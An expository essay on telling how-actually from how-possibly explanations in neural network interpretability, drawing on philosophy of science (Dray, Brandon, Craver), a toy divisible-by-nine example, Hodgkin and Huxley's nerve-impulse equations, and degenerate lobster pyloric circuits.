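# Telling how-actually from how-possibly explanations of neural network behaviour

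## When two mechanisms give the same answers

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out which parts of the network carry which information and how one step of its computation leads to the next. Such an explanation can predict every output of a network and still describe a mechanism that the network does not use. Philosophers of science call an explanation "how-possibly" if it describes a mechanism that would produce the behaviour, but there isn't enough evidence that this mechanism is the one at work. They call it "how-actually" if it describes the parts, activities and organisation that in fact produce the behaviour.

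### Two programs for one task

Take two computer programs, each far simpler than any useful network. Both receive a whole number from 0 to 99 and output "yes" if it is divisible by nine and "no" if it isn't. The first program holds a table with a hundred entries, one per number. It finds the entry for the input and outputs it, and where it finds no entry it outputs "no". The second program adds up the digits of the input and outputs "yes" if the total is 0, 9 or 18. (This works because a number with tens digit a and units digit b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Nine always divides the 9a, so it divides the whole number exactly when it divides a + b.)

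Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can try all hundred numbers, but each program will answer yes to the same twelve and no to the other 88. Running all hundred again will give the same answers.

The two programs give different answers for some inputs outside the range, such as 117, which is 13 times 9. The table has no entry for 117, so the first program outputs "no". The second adds 1, 1 and 7, gets 9 and outputs "yes".

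Damage separates them too, most of the time. Flip the table's entry for 54 and the first program gets 54 wrong and the other 99 numbers right. In the second program every input passes through the same few parts, so damage tends to spread, but how far depends on the part:

| Damage to the digit-summing program | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tens digit stuck at 0 | 24 |
| Units digit stuck at 0 | 24 |
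| Total stuck at 0 | 88 |
| 9 missing from the accepted totals | 10 |
| 0 missing from the accepted totals | 1 |
| 18 missing from the accepted totals | 1 |

One can also stop a program halfway and look at its intermediate values. On 54, the digit-summing program holds a 5, a 4 and then a 9, and on 63 it holds a 6, a 3 and then a 9. The table program has no such 9. This is limited evidence of how a program reaches its answer, since a programmer could add a line to the table program that computes the digit sum and then ignores it. To test whether the 9 affects the answer, one has to change it, say to an 8, and see whether the "yes" becomes a "no".

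### When a result counts as evidence

The hundred matching answers fail to separate the programs because either program was bound to produce them. In general, a result favours one explanation over a rival only if the two make it unequally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives this principle as the law of likelihood, and takes the ratio of the two probabilities as the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, puts that ratio to work:

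P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(E | A) / P(E | B)) × (P(A) / P(B))

Here A and B are rival explanations, E is a result, and P(E | A) is the probability of the result if A is true. The last factor is the odds of A against B before the result was known, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The evidence affects the odds only through the middle ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* emphasizes.

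For the hundred matching answers the ratio is 1 to 1, so the odds don't change. Suppose an investigator then damages one randomly chosen part of an unknown program, and exactly one answer goes wrong. This result is certain if the program is the table and its parts are the hundred entries. If the program sums digits, the probability is one in three, because only two of its six parts would give that result. The ratio is therefore 3 to 1 in favour of the table, and an investigator who began with even odds should now be 75% confident in it. If the investigator repairs the part and repeats the test, the ratios multiply, so a second single error brings the total to 9 to 1 and a third brings it to 27 to 1. If the damage had spoiled 24 answers instead, it would have ruled out the table, because damaging one entry can spoil only one answer.

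Those figures depend on an assumption about what counts as a part. Suppose the lookup step can also break, and that breaking it spoils many answers. The table program then has 101 parts, and a result with more than one error has a probability of 1 in 101 under the table and 2 in 3 under digit-summing. Such a result favours digit-summing by about 67 to 1, which is strong evidence but no longer refutes the table.

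A more serious limit is that the odds compare only the listed explanations. A third program might subtract nine repeatedly until less than nine is left, and output "yes" if the remainder is 0. It would also output "yes" for 117, so that result rules out the table without establishing that the program sums digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evidence can refute every listed competitor of a hypothesis, and some alternative that nobody has thought of may still fit the evidence better. Once someone has thought of it, a new test is usually easy to find. Here, 999 would distinguish the two programs. Its digits add up to 27, which is not among the accepted totals, so the digit-summing program wrongly outputs "no" while the subtracting program outputs "yes".

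The classical school of statistics, founded on the work of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, rejects both Bayesian methods and the law of likelihood, and so rejects this account of evidence. The dispute matters little for the study of neural networks, because researchers can seldom put exact probabilities on what a network would do under a rival explanation. The rule is mostly useful as a reminder to ask of any test how likely its result would be if the rival explanation were true.

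### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and it passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, often just replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A layer's activations form a vector, which feeds the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keep a vector for every token at every layer, and end with a probability for each possible next token.

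A network's weights start out random. A training procedure then compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples, adjusting the weights each time to reduce the error. People write this procedure but not the mechanism that results from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in almost all cases they do not understand that mechanism either.

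A network could do the divisible-by-nine task in either of the ways above. Suppose it has twenty inputs, one for each possible tens digit and one for each possible ones digit, set to 1 if the digit is present and 0 otherwise. One choice of weights makes the network a lookup table, with a hundred hidden units that are each active for a single pair of digits and an output that adds up the twelve units for multiples of nine. Another choice uses a single hidden unit that adds the two digits, with weights from 0 to 9 on each set of ten inputs. For 54 its activation is 5 + 4 = 9, and the next layer tests for 0, 9 and 18. Both networks have zero error on the numbers from 0 to 99, so we can't tell from a low error which one training has produced.

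The problem also arises with larger tasks. In a recurrent network, activations feed back into the network, while in a feed-forward network, numbers travel in one direction only. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin that gives the same outputs for the same inputs at any chosen time horizon. The two are organised quite differently, but no record of inputs and outputs at that horizon can distinguish them.

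Unlike with a brain, anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and every activation on any input. But the file doesn't include a description of what these numbers are for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as having billions of weights, with each neuron connected to thousands of others and most neurons apparently doing several distinct jobs. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that designers may also not understand how a network learns, even though they have full access to the learning process.

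Researchers disagree about how tangled the inner workings of neural networks are. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that people have been misreading the tangle. One neuron in an early image-recognition network responds to both cars and cats, so it seems to do two unrelated jobs, but he contends that it responds to a V shape common to both. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, also gives the sceptics' replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at under 0.01%. Both readings of the neuron predict that it will respond to pictures of cars and cats, so those pictures cannot decide between them, but a picture of a bare V might.

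### Features, circuits and interventions

The V shape is an example of a feature, a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent. Researchers often identify a feature with a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular weighted mixture of many units, rather than with a single neuron.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. In the digit-summing network it would be the summing unit, the units that test its total, and the connections between them. In practice the word often has a weaker meaning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full network's performance on a task, and notes that what counts as a circuit then depends on the method used to find it. Such a circuit may well be the mechanism,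 but the definition doesn't guarantee it, because performance depends only on outputs.

The word "mechanistic" is used just as loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical use, which requires a claim about what causes what between input and output, from a broad one that covers any description of a network's insides. Only the narrow use fits a how-actually explanation, and causal claims need to be tested with interventions.

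Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher removes a component, or replaces its activation with a neutral value such as zero or its average over many inputs, and observes how the output changes. Holding the units digit at 0 in the second program was an ablation.

Activation patching replaces a value with one from another run instead of a neutral one. In the digit-summing program, copying the total from a run on 53, which is 8, into a run on 54 would flip the output from "yes" to "no". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method for language models with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations from that run. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from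 the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to produce the other answer. If the output stays "Rome", the information that distinguishes the prompts was somewhere else.

Suppose that patching an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one asking which city the Colosseum is in changes the answer to "Paris". The activation may carry the identity of the landmark, from which later layers work out the city, or it may carry the city already worked out. Both accounts predict "Paris", so the result doesn't favour either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for interventions generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Showing that a component matters doesn't establish what it does, so researchers need tests on which the competing accounts disagree. One such test would be to patch the same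 activation into a prompt that asks when the Colosseum was built. The answer should move towards 1889, when the Eiffel Tower was completed, if the activation carries the landmark's identity, but not if it carries only the city.

### What depends on the difference

For a user who only ever enters numbers from 0 to 99, the table and the digit-summing program work equally well, and an explanation that mistakes one for the other does no harm. The mistake matters when somebody wants to change the program. An engineer can change the answer for 63 alone by editing a single entry in the table. The digit-summing program has no part that handles only 63, so an engineer who mistook it for a table would break other answers while trying to change that one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts it as a main virtue of mechanistic explanations that they identify the components and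 activities responsible for a behaviour, and so indicate how one might control it.

New inputs are the larger worry, particularly for anyone who wants to call a network safe in untested situations. Rival mechanisms can agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next, as the table and the digit sum do at 117. Sharkey and colleagues therefore link understanding a network to using knowledge of its mechanisms, either to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to achieve some other practical goal.

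For very small networks such predictions are already possible. One set of problems in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses recurrent networks of about twenty units that contain six counters. The task is to find the step at which each output starts to repeat. The answer can exceed ten trillion, but a permitted run of the network shows only 1,024 steps, and a different set of counters could match all of them and start to repeat at a different step. The AI model Astra solved all twenty problems from the weights by modular arithmetic, without running any of the networks.

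## What philosophers mean by how-possibly and how-actually explanations

### From Dray to Bokulich

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced the how-possibly explanation in 1957. He was replying to Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and earlier conditions, so that anyone who knew them would have expected it. But Dray thought that people often ask for an explanation because what happened seemed impossible, and that the answer then has to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened" (quoted in Pearson 2018, *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*).

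Suppose someone believes that a network needs a separate unit for every two-digit number to pick out the multiples of nine, and then finds one that does it with a handful of units. Pointing out that a network could add the digits and check the total resolves the puzzle, even if this network does something else. Dray considers this explanation complete because it fully answers how a small network could do the task. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes such an explanation from a mere proof of possibility. The small network's perfect score already proves that a few units are enough, but the explanation must also let the puzzled person imagine how.

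In 1990, Robert Brandon treated how-possibly explanations in evolutionary biology as unfinished. To explain a trait as an adaptation, he argued, a biologist ideally needs five kinds of evidence: that selection acted on the trait, what in the environment caused it to do so, that the trait is heritable, how the population was structured, and which versions of the trait are older. A biologist with only some of this evidence has a how-possibly explanation. More evidence moves it along a continuum until it counts as how-actually. Resnik took a similar view in *How-Possibly Explanations in Biology* (1991), adding that these explanations help biologists develop theories and suggest new areas of research long before anyone can confirm them.

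Pearson notices that most of Resnik's examples are also incomplete because they leave out some of the explanatory factors, regardless of the evidence for the rest. Both problems, lack of evidence and missing factors, occur in accounts of neural networks. A proposed circuit may include every step from input to output but be untested, or researchers may have confirmed every step they know of and still be missing several. Experiments on the known steps would fix only the lack of evidence.

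Dray's position still has defenders. In 2010 Patrick Forber distinguished "local" how-possibly explanations, which are speculative accounts of a particular population, from "global" ones, which use a formal model to show that an outcome is consistent with certain assumptions. A global explanation is complete once it has shown this. Pearson finds Forber's account of global explanations too narrow because it covers only formal models. He argues that people also ask whether a general strategy of explanation suits a phenomenon at all, and that a how-possibly explanation can settle that question even if its details are wrong. Pearson's example is Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century biologist who built crude physical models of animal development.

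There is room for both views, but someone who wants to know what a particular trained network is doing is asking Brandon's kind of question, and for that purpose a how-possibly explanation is unfinished. Philosophers who study mechanisms have mostly treated how-possibly models the same way, according to *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025).

Bokulich (2014) observes in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* that philosophers agree surprisingly little on where the line between how-possibly and how-actually explanations falls. Dray and Forber draw it by the aim of the explanation and Brandon by the evidence, while the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver also asks for correct detail. Bokulich's example is tiger bush, the striped vegetation of some semi-arid regions, which several kinds of simulation can reproduce. She argues that scientists must decide how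 abstractly to describe the phenomenon before asking whether an explanation of it is how-actually. They may be confident of a mechanism in outline while every more detailed description of it is still a guess.

### The equations that predicted the nerve impulse

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), built his account around a famous success in neuroscience. A resting nerve cell has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. When the cell fires, the voltage shoots up to about +35, drops below its resting value and recovers, and for a while the cell is harder to excite. This is an action potential, and it happens because the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current across the membrane of a squid's giant axon:

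I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The other three are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage, and n, m and h, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Hodgkin and Huxley, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, found how these three variables change with voltage and time by fitting curves to data from the voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter measures the current. From the result they could derive the impulse's shape, threshold and speed, along with several other features.

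The expression m³h looks like a description of a mechanism, and Hodgkin and Huxley had one in mind. Three "activation molecules" would each have to move across the membrane before sodium could pass, and one "inactivation molecule" could block the sodium. If m is the probability that a given activation molecule has moved, and h is the probability that the inactivation molecule is absent, then m³h is the probability that sodium can pass. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, for example, m³h is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the membrane has a tenth of its maximum sodium conductance.

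Yet Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought equations of a very different form could have described the clamp data equally well, and would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. They had used two variables for sodium because two were easier to fit than one. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that they could have put the conductances in lookup tables. The predictions were about as probable under many other mechanisms as under the activation molecules, so the likelihood ratio did not favour the molecules. The electrical data did provide some evidence against particular rivals. Hodgkin recalled that they had abandoned an earlier idea, that carriers took the ions across the membrane, because it didn't fit the nearly linear relation they had measured between current and voltage.

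The evidence for a mechanism came later, from other research. Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille each started working on the assumption that ions pass through water-filled protein pores, with separate pores for sodium and potassium and gates that open and close. Hille remembered that at annual meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent colleagues asked anyone using the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists eventually isolated and sequenced the channels, and physiologists recorded the current through single ones. Craver calls the fit between the 1952 equations and the channels imperfect and merely fortuitous, but some features do correspond, which shows that a how-possibly account can be partly right before anyone has good reason to believe it.

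Hodgkin and Huxley's equations show how the current depends on voltage and time, but Craver argues that this doesn't make them an explanation, because a mathematical dependence doesn't indicate which quantity is the cause. The equation for a pendulum lets one calculate the period from the length or the length from the period, but only the length is a cause. Craver grants that Hodgkin and Huxley had a partial explanation that wasn't in the equations, since they knew that ions crossing the membrane produce the impulse. They didn't know why the membrane's conductance changes when it does.

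### Craver's scale

Craver grades models by how much of a mechanism they describe and how accurately they describe it. Combining these two criteria gives roughly five grades. The examples in the table are about an unfamiliar network that picks out multiples of nine.

| Grade | What it offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal model | Inputs and outputs only | It outputs "yes" for twelve of the numbers from 0 to 99 |
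| Sketch | Some of the mechanism, with gaps | Something combines the two digits, and later units decide |
| How-possibly model | A conjectured mechanism that would produce the behaviour | A unit could add the digits, and later units could test for 0, 9 and 18 |
| How-plausibly model | A conjecture that fits what is known about the parts | The same, and the network has a unit with connections from all twenty inputs |
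| How-actually model | The real parts, activities and organisation | The same, and tests confirm that the unit adds the digits and that the answer depends on its total |

Sketches are harmless as long as people remember the gaps. Craver warns about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can stand for an activity that nobody has identified. These terms are common in interpretability research. If a researcher reports that a layer "processes" the digits and everyone forgets that the word is a placeholder, they only have the illusion of understanding.

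In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver made the top grade a formal requirement, the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M. As *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes it, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) suggests this may be too strict for current neuroscience and discusses a looser version, 3M++. The paper's example is an image-recognition network whose layers researchers can map onto successive stages of the primate visual system. Such a mapping is better evidence that the stages match than that the causal relations do, because two systems could have similar activity at each stage but get from one stage to the next differently.

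### Testing the account of the behaviour

Craver lists tests for telling how-actually explanations from how-possibly ones, and calls the list preliminary and incomplete. He starts with the behaviour to be explained, because a mechanism that accounts for a small part of it may not account for the rest.

An explanation should cover the conditions that prevent the behaviour. Someone who understands the mechanism of the nerve impulse can explain why it stops when tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, or when sodium is removed from the fluid around the cell. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), describe a comparable failure in CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. An account in which CLIP recognises apples purely by shape and colour can't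 explain this mistake. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

Other conditions change the behaviour without stopping it. For a nerve impulse, these conditions include the neuron's diameter, the density of its channels and the concentration of sodium outside the cell. With CLIP, one could gradually shrink or blur the label. A how-actually explanation should predict roughly how legible the word has to be before the answer changes.

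Non-standard conditions are often more revealing than normal ones, because two mechanisms can account equally well for normal behaviour but behave differently elsewhere. The voltage clamp puts a cell in a state that would never occur in a living squid. In a network, researchers can use inputs unlike any in training, or set an internal value that no ordinary input produces. For example, two programs might each compute the digit sum of a two-digit number. One outputs "yes" only if the sum is 0, 9 or 18, and the other outputs "yes" if the sum is divisible by nine. They compute the same sums and give the same answers on all hundred ordinary inputs, because no two-digit number has a digit sum above 18. If an experimenter forces the sum to 27, the first program outputs "no" and the second outputs "yes".

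By-products can distinguish mechanisms even though they don't contribute to the behaviour. When sodium channels open, a tiny amount of charge moves across the membrane. This "gating charge" apparently plays no role in the cell's electrical activity, but any correct account of the channel has to include something that moves it. The digit-summing network has by-products too. The digits of 53 and 71 both add up to 8, so every activation after the sum is the same for both numbers, although the task requires only that the network answer "no" to each. In the lookup network a different unit is active for each number, so identical activations after the first step would be evidence for digit-summing.

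### Testing the parts

A proposed mechanism can reproduce all this behaviour even if its parts are fictional, as the activation molecules were. Craver therefore adds five tests for whether a proposed part is real and belongs in the explanation.

By Craver's test, real parts have a stable cluster of properties. Doubts about ion channels faded as researchers worked out their structure, their subtypes and their response to various chemicals. Features in neural networks meet this test less well. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes the problem of "feature splitting", in which the experimenter's choices determine whether the tool finds many fine-grained features or fewer coarse ones. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual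 features can also vary between independently trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupy (broader sets of directions) are reproducible. The subspaces therefore meet Craver's test better than the individual features do.

Several independent methods should be able to detect the part. Biologists have purified sodium channels, recorded from single ones, altered them by mutation and seen them through an electron microscope. Craver repeats an adage that "all techniques stink, but they stink in different ways", so an error in one is unlikely to recur in the others. For a network, one might read a unit's weights, record its activations and intervene on it. A second sparse autoencoder is a weaker check, because both rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Even a single method can give different results depending on how it is applied, and Hu and colleagues note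 that the outcome of activation patching can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and measures the effect.

Researchers should also be able to use the part to change something else. For example, they can manipulate sodium channels to alter the membrane's voltage and open potassium channels. This requirement excludes things that only predict an outcome, such as a rooster's crow, which predicts the dawn but can't be used to bring it on. For a component of a network, Hu and colleagues want researchers to go further and state what operation it performs, then derive which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay much the same. If a unit holds the digit sum, raising that sum from 8 to 9 or from 17 to 18 should turn a "no" into a "yes".

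The part must exist in the conditions that the explanation is about. Something that appears only in a contrived experiment can't explain everyday behaviour. A researcher might multiply an activation by ten and see a large change in a language model's output, but the change may depend on a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. Forcing the digit sum to 27 is a good test of how a program uses the sum, provided that the program also computes and uses the sum on ordinary inputs.

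Finally, the part has to be relevant. A nerve cell's DNA is real, stable and easy to detect, but it doesn't help explain the impulse's shape. An experimenter can test relevance by altering or removing the part and watching the whole, or by stimulating the whole and watching the part. Both tests are necessary, because the unused digit sum in the lookup program changes with the input, yet deleting it changes no answer. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers ablate attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens, later components can partly compensate, and by different amounts on different inputs. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

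An explanation that passes these tests identifies real, relevant parts, but Craver also requires it to describe their activities and organisation correctly. For sodium channels, it matters when they open, how long they stay open and that they are densely packed where the axon leaves the cell body. Likewise, a list of important units in a network does not show what each unit does or which units feed into which others. The tests are better at identifying weak explanations than at confirming strong ones, and Craver concedes that there is no clear threshold of evidence for counting a posited part as real.

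### Objections to Craver's account

Many philosophers hold that a good explanation can leave out how its steps are carried out. For example, one can explain a calculation by giving the algorithm, whatever hardware it runs on. Craver accepts that higher-level explanations exist and denies that Hodgkin and Huxley rejected them. They wanted to know why the conductance changes, and their equations described the change without explaining it. But Craver also thinks that adding the underlying detail lets one answer more questions about what would happen if things were different.

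Bokulich's view of abstraction seems the better guide for networks. "This network adds the digits" may be a how-actually explanation even while "a single unit adds them, with weights from 0 to 9" is still how-possibly. The abstract claim is easier to establish because it is compatible with many arrangements of units. It can omit details, but it must be true of what happens inside the network. The network must have an internal state that tracks the sum, and changing that state must change the answer.

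Another objection comes from Bas van Fraassen, who argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a why-question, and that what counts as an answer depends on the context and on the alternatives the questioner has in mind. For example, the label on an apple explains why CLIP classified it as a phone rather than an apple, while the particular word on the label explains why CLIP classified it as a phone rather than a laptop. Craver agrees that context determines which information is relevant and how much detail is enough. But he thinks that once the question is fixed, whether a piece of information bears on the answer is an objective fact. For instance, whether CLIP uses the apple's colour doesn't depend on which features interest the person asking.

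Philosophers also disagree about what an explanation is. On the ontic view, which Craver defends, the explanation is the mechanism itself, and a text or diagram is good to the extent that it captures that mechanism. On the epistemic view, associated with William Bechtel, scientists explain by using descriptions, diagrams and models, so an account of explanation has to consider how people reason with them. Bokulich (2016) also rejects the ontic view in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation*. She argues that scientists explain a phenomenon as they have represented it within a research programme, and that this view better accounts for the role of idealised models and even fictions.

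The ontic and epistemic views differ less in practice than they seem to. Elsewhere Bokulich describes her approach as broadly realist and requires an explanation to give genuine insight into how the world is. Suppose a digit-summing network has weights of 0.98, 2.03 and 2.99, and the explanation gives them as 1, 2 and 3. On a strict reading of the ontic view, the rounding would be a flaw, while someone who holds the epistemic view might prefer the round numbers because they make the addition easier to see. But neither should accept digit-summing as the explanation of a network that uses a lookup table.

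### Bringing the distinction to neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the ontic side. They count an account of a network as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions: it must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. "Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software that chooses words from its probabilities or connects it to tools. "Ontic" means that the entities in the explanation are real. Saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it gives a causal explanation, but the aether doesn't exist. "Causal-mechanistic" means that the explanation runs from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms mentions real things but skips the steps. An explanation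 is falsifiable, in the usual sense, if some possible result would refute it. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), keeps this definition and adds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has mechanistic faithfulness, which they call "explanatory faithfulness", if its internal steps also match the network's. By their definition, the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer should be close to the network's actual activations. The lookup table and the digit sum are behaviourally faithful to each other on the numbers from 0 to 99, but not mechanistically faithful.

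Matching activations wouldn't be enough for Craver, since the network might compute a matching digit sum and never use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this partly with an account, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, of when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent, for example by patching in values that lead the network to treat the Colosseum as being in Paris.

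Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it would be a near miracle for an explanation to be badly wrong if it predicts the activations at every layer and those activations behave as representations under intervention. They borrow this reasoning from an argument that successful scientific theories are probably close to the truth. Hodgkin and Huxley's caution about their own successful equations is a reason to be careful with this reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than Hodgkin and Huxley had, because the explanation must also get the intermediate steps right. But getting them right is surprising only if the available rival explanations would have failed, and researchers have to check whether they would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak.

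They also argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* disagrees. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels contains the real mechanism, and according to the paper, there is no reason to expect "One True Decomposition" of a network either. It would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. It also defends studying behaviour as a source of evidence about mechanisms, particularly edge cases and patterns of breakdown, the kinds of conditions Craver wants an explanation to cover.

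On this view, a network could have several how-actually explanations, such as one in terms of digits and totals and another in terms of individual weights, but they would have to be compatible. If two explanations predict different answers when an experimenter changes the same activation in the same way, at least one is wrong, whatever purpose that explanation serves.

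## Different circuits with the same output in animal nervous systems

Biologists know many systems that show degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined in 2001 as the ability of elements with different structures to do the same job or give the same output. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* (Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov, 2016) gives the genetic code as an example, because several different triplets of nucleotides can code for one amino acid.

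Redundant parts are identical copies that behave alike in all conditions. Degenerate parts behave alike only in some conditions, as *Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex systems, points out. The lookup table and the digit-summing program are degenerate, so at 117 it matters which of them produced the answer. It would never matter with two copies of the table, because those are redundant.

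### Twenty million versions of one circuit

A small group of neurons controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order in a repeating cycle called the pyloric rhythm, which takes about one and a half seconds in lobsters. The PD neurons belong to a pacemaker that bursts on its own and inhibits LP and PY. When the pacemaker's burst ends, both rebound from the inhibition and fire, LP sooner than PY.

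Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They reduced it to three model neurons, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for PY. Each had eight kinds of membrane conductance, which determine how readily ions flow through it. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved realistically in isolation. Seven synapses connected the neurons. Four of these could have any of five strengths, from 0 (no synapse) to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron almost at a fixed voltage. The three synapses onto PY could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore

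(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 20,250,000

and Prinz and colleagues simulated them all, which took several months.

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They accepted a model circuit only if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

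These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and across them six of the seven synapses took every strength from absent to strongest. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with nearly the same rhythm in which every conductance they plot differs at least threefold. Even when they selected only circuits whose 15 features were all within 10% of a chosen example's, most synapses covered the whole range.

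The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the accepted circuits. Biologists had already found this synapse to be weak in real animals. So if the model is roughly right, the rhythm alone is decent evidence that this synapse is weak, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the individual strengths of the other six. Their combination still matters a lot, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed.

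The simulations show that lobsters could have widely different circuits, which is a how-possibly result. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues (2007) used their own experiments and models to challenge the inference that real circuits are built this way. The best support for that inference comes from measurements in animals. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which the conductances of the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals. They also concede that a real circuit must keep working while various chemicals modulate it, which could rule out some of the combinations that passed their test.

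### Why the average circuit may not work

Biologists often measure the properties of a circuit in many animals and build a model from the averages. This is reasonable if the differences between animals are experimental noise. But if the animals have different combinations of values that work, the averages may form a combination that no animal has and that doesn't work.

In a 2002 paper, Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues randomly varied the conductances of a model neuron and collected the versions that fired a single spike in each burst. A neuron built from the average conductances of this collection fired three spikes per burst. The combinations that produced single-spike bursts lay in a curved region, and the average of points in a curved region can fall outside it.

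Averaging artificial networks can fail in the same way. In the digit-summing network, each digit's weight is the digit itself. A second network could give each digit d the weight 9 − d and accept the same totals. Its total would be 18 minus the digit sum, so it would reach 0, 9 or 18 for the same numbers as the first network and also get all hundred right. If we average the two networks, every digit has a weight of 4.5 and the total is always 9. The averaged network therefore outputs "yes" for every number and is wrong 88 times.

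### Conditions that bring out the differences

Circuits that produce the same output under normal conditions often behave differently under abnormal ones. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) reports that when experimenters expose pyloric circuits to extreme temperatures, the rhythm "crashes" in ways that differ between animals.

Period and burst timing describe a rhythm well only while it is regular. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, therefore divided recordings from 426 crabs into almost 95,000 stretches of 20 seconds and used an algorithm to place stretches with similar spike patterns close together on a map. They labelled 57% of the stretches as regular. In others, the LP neuron skipped cycles or fell silent while the PD neuron kept bursting, or both fired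 irregularly. Changing the circuit's environment, or cutting the nerve that supplies the circuit with modulating chemicals, altered how often each pattern occurred.

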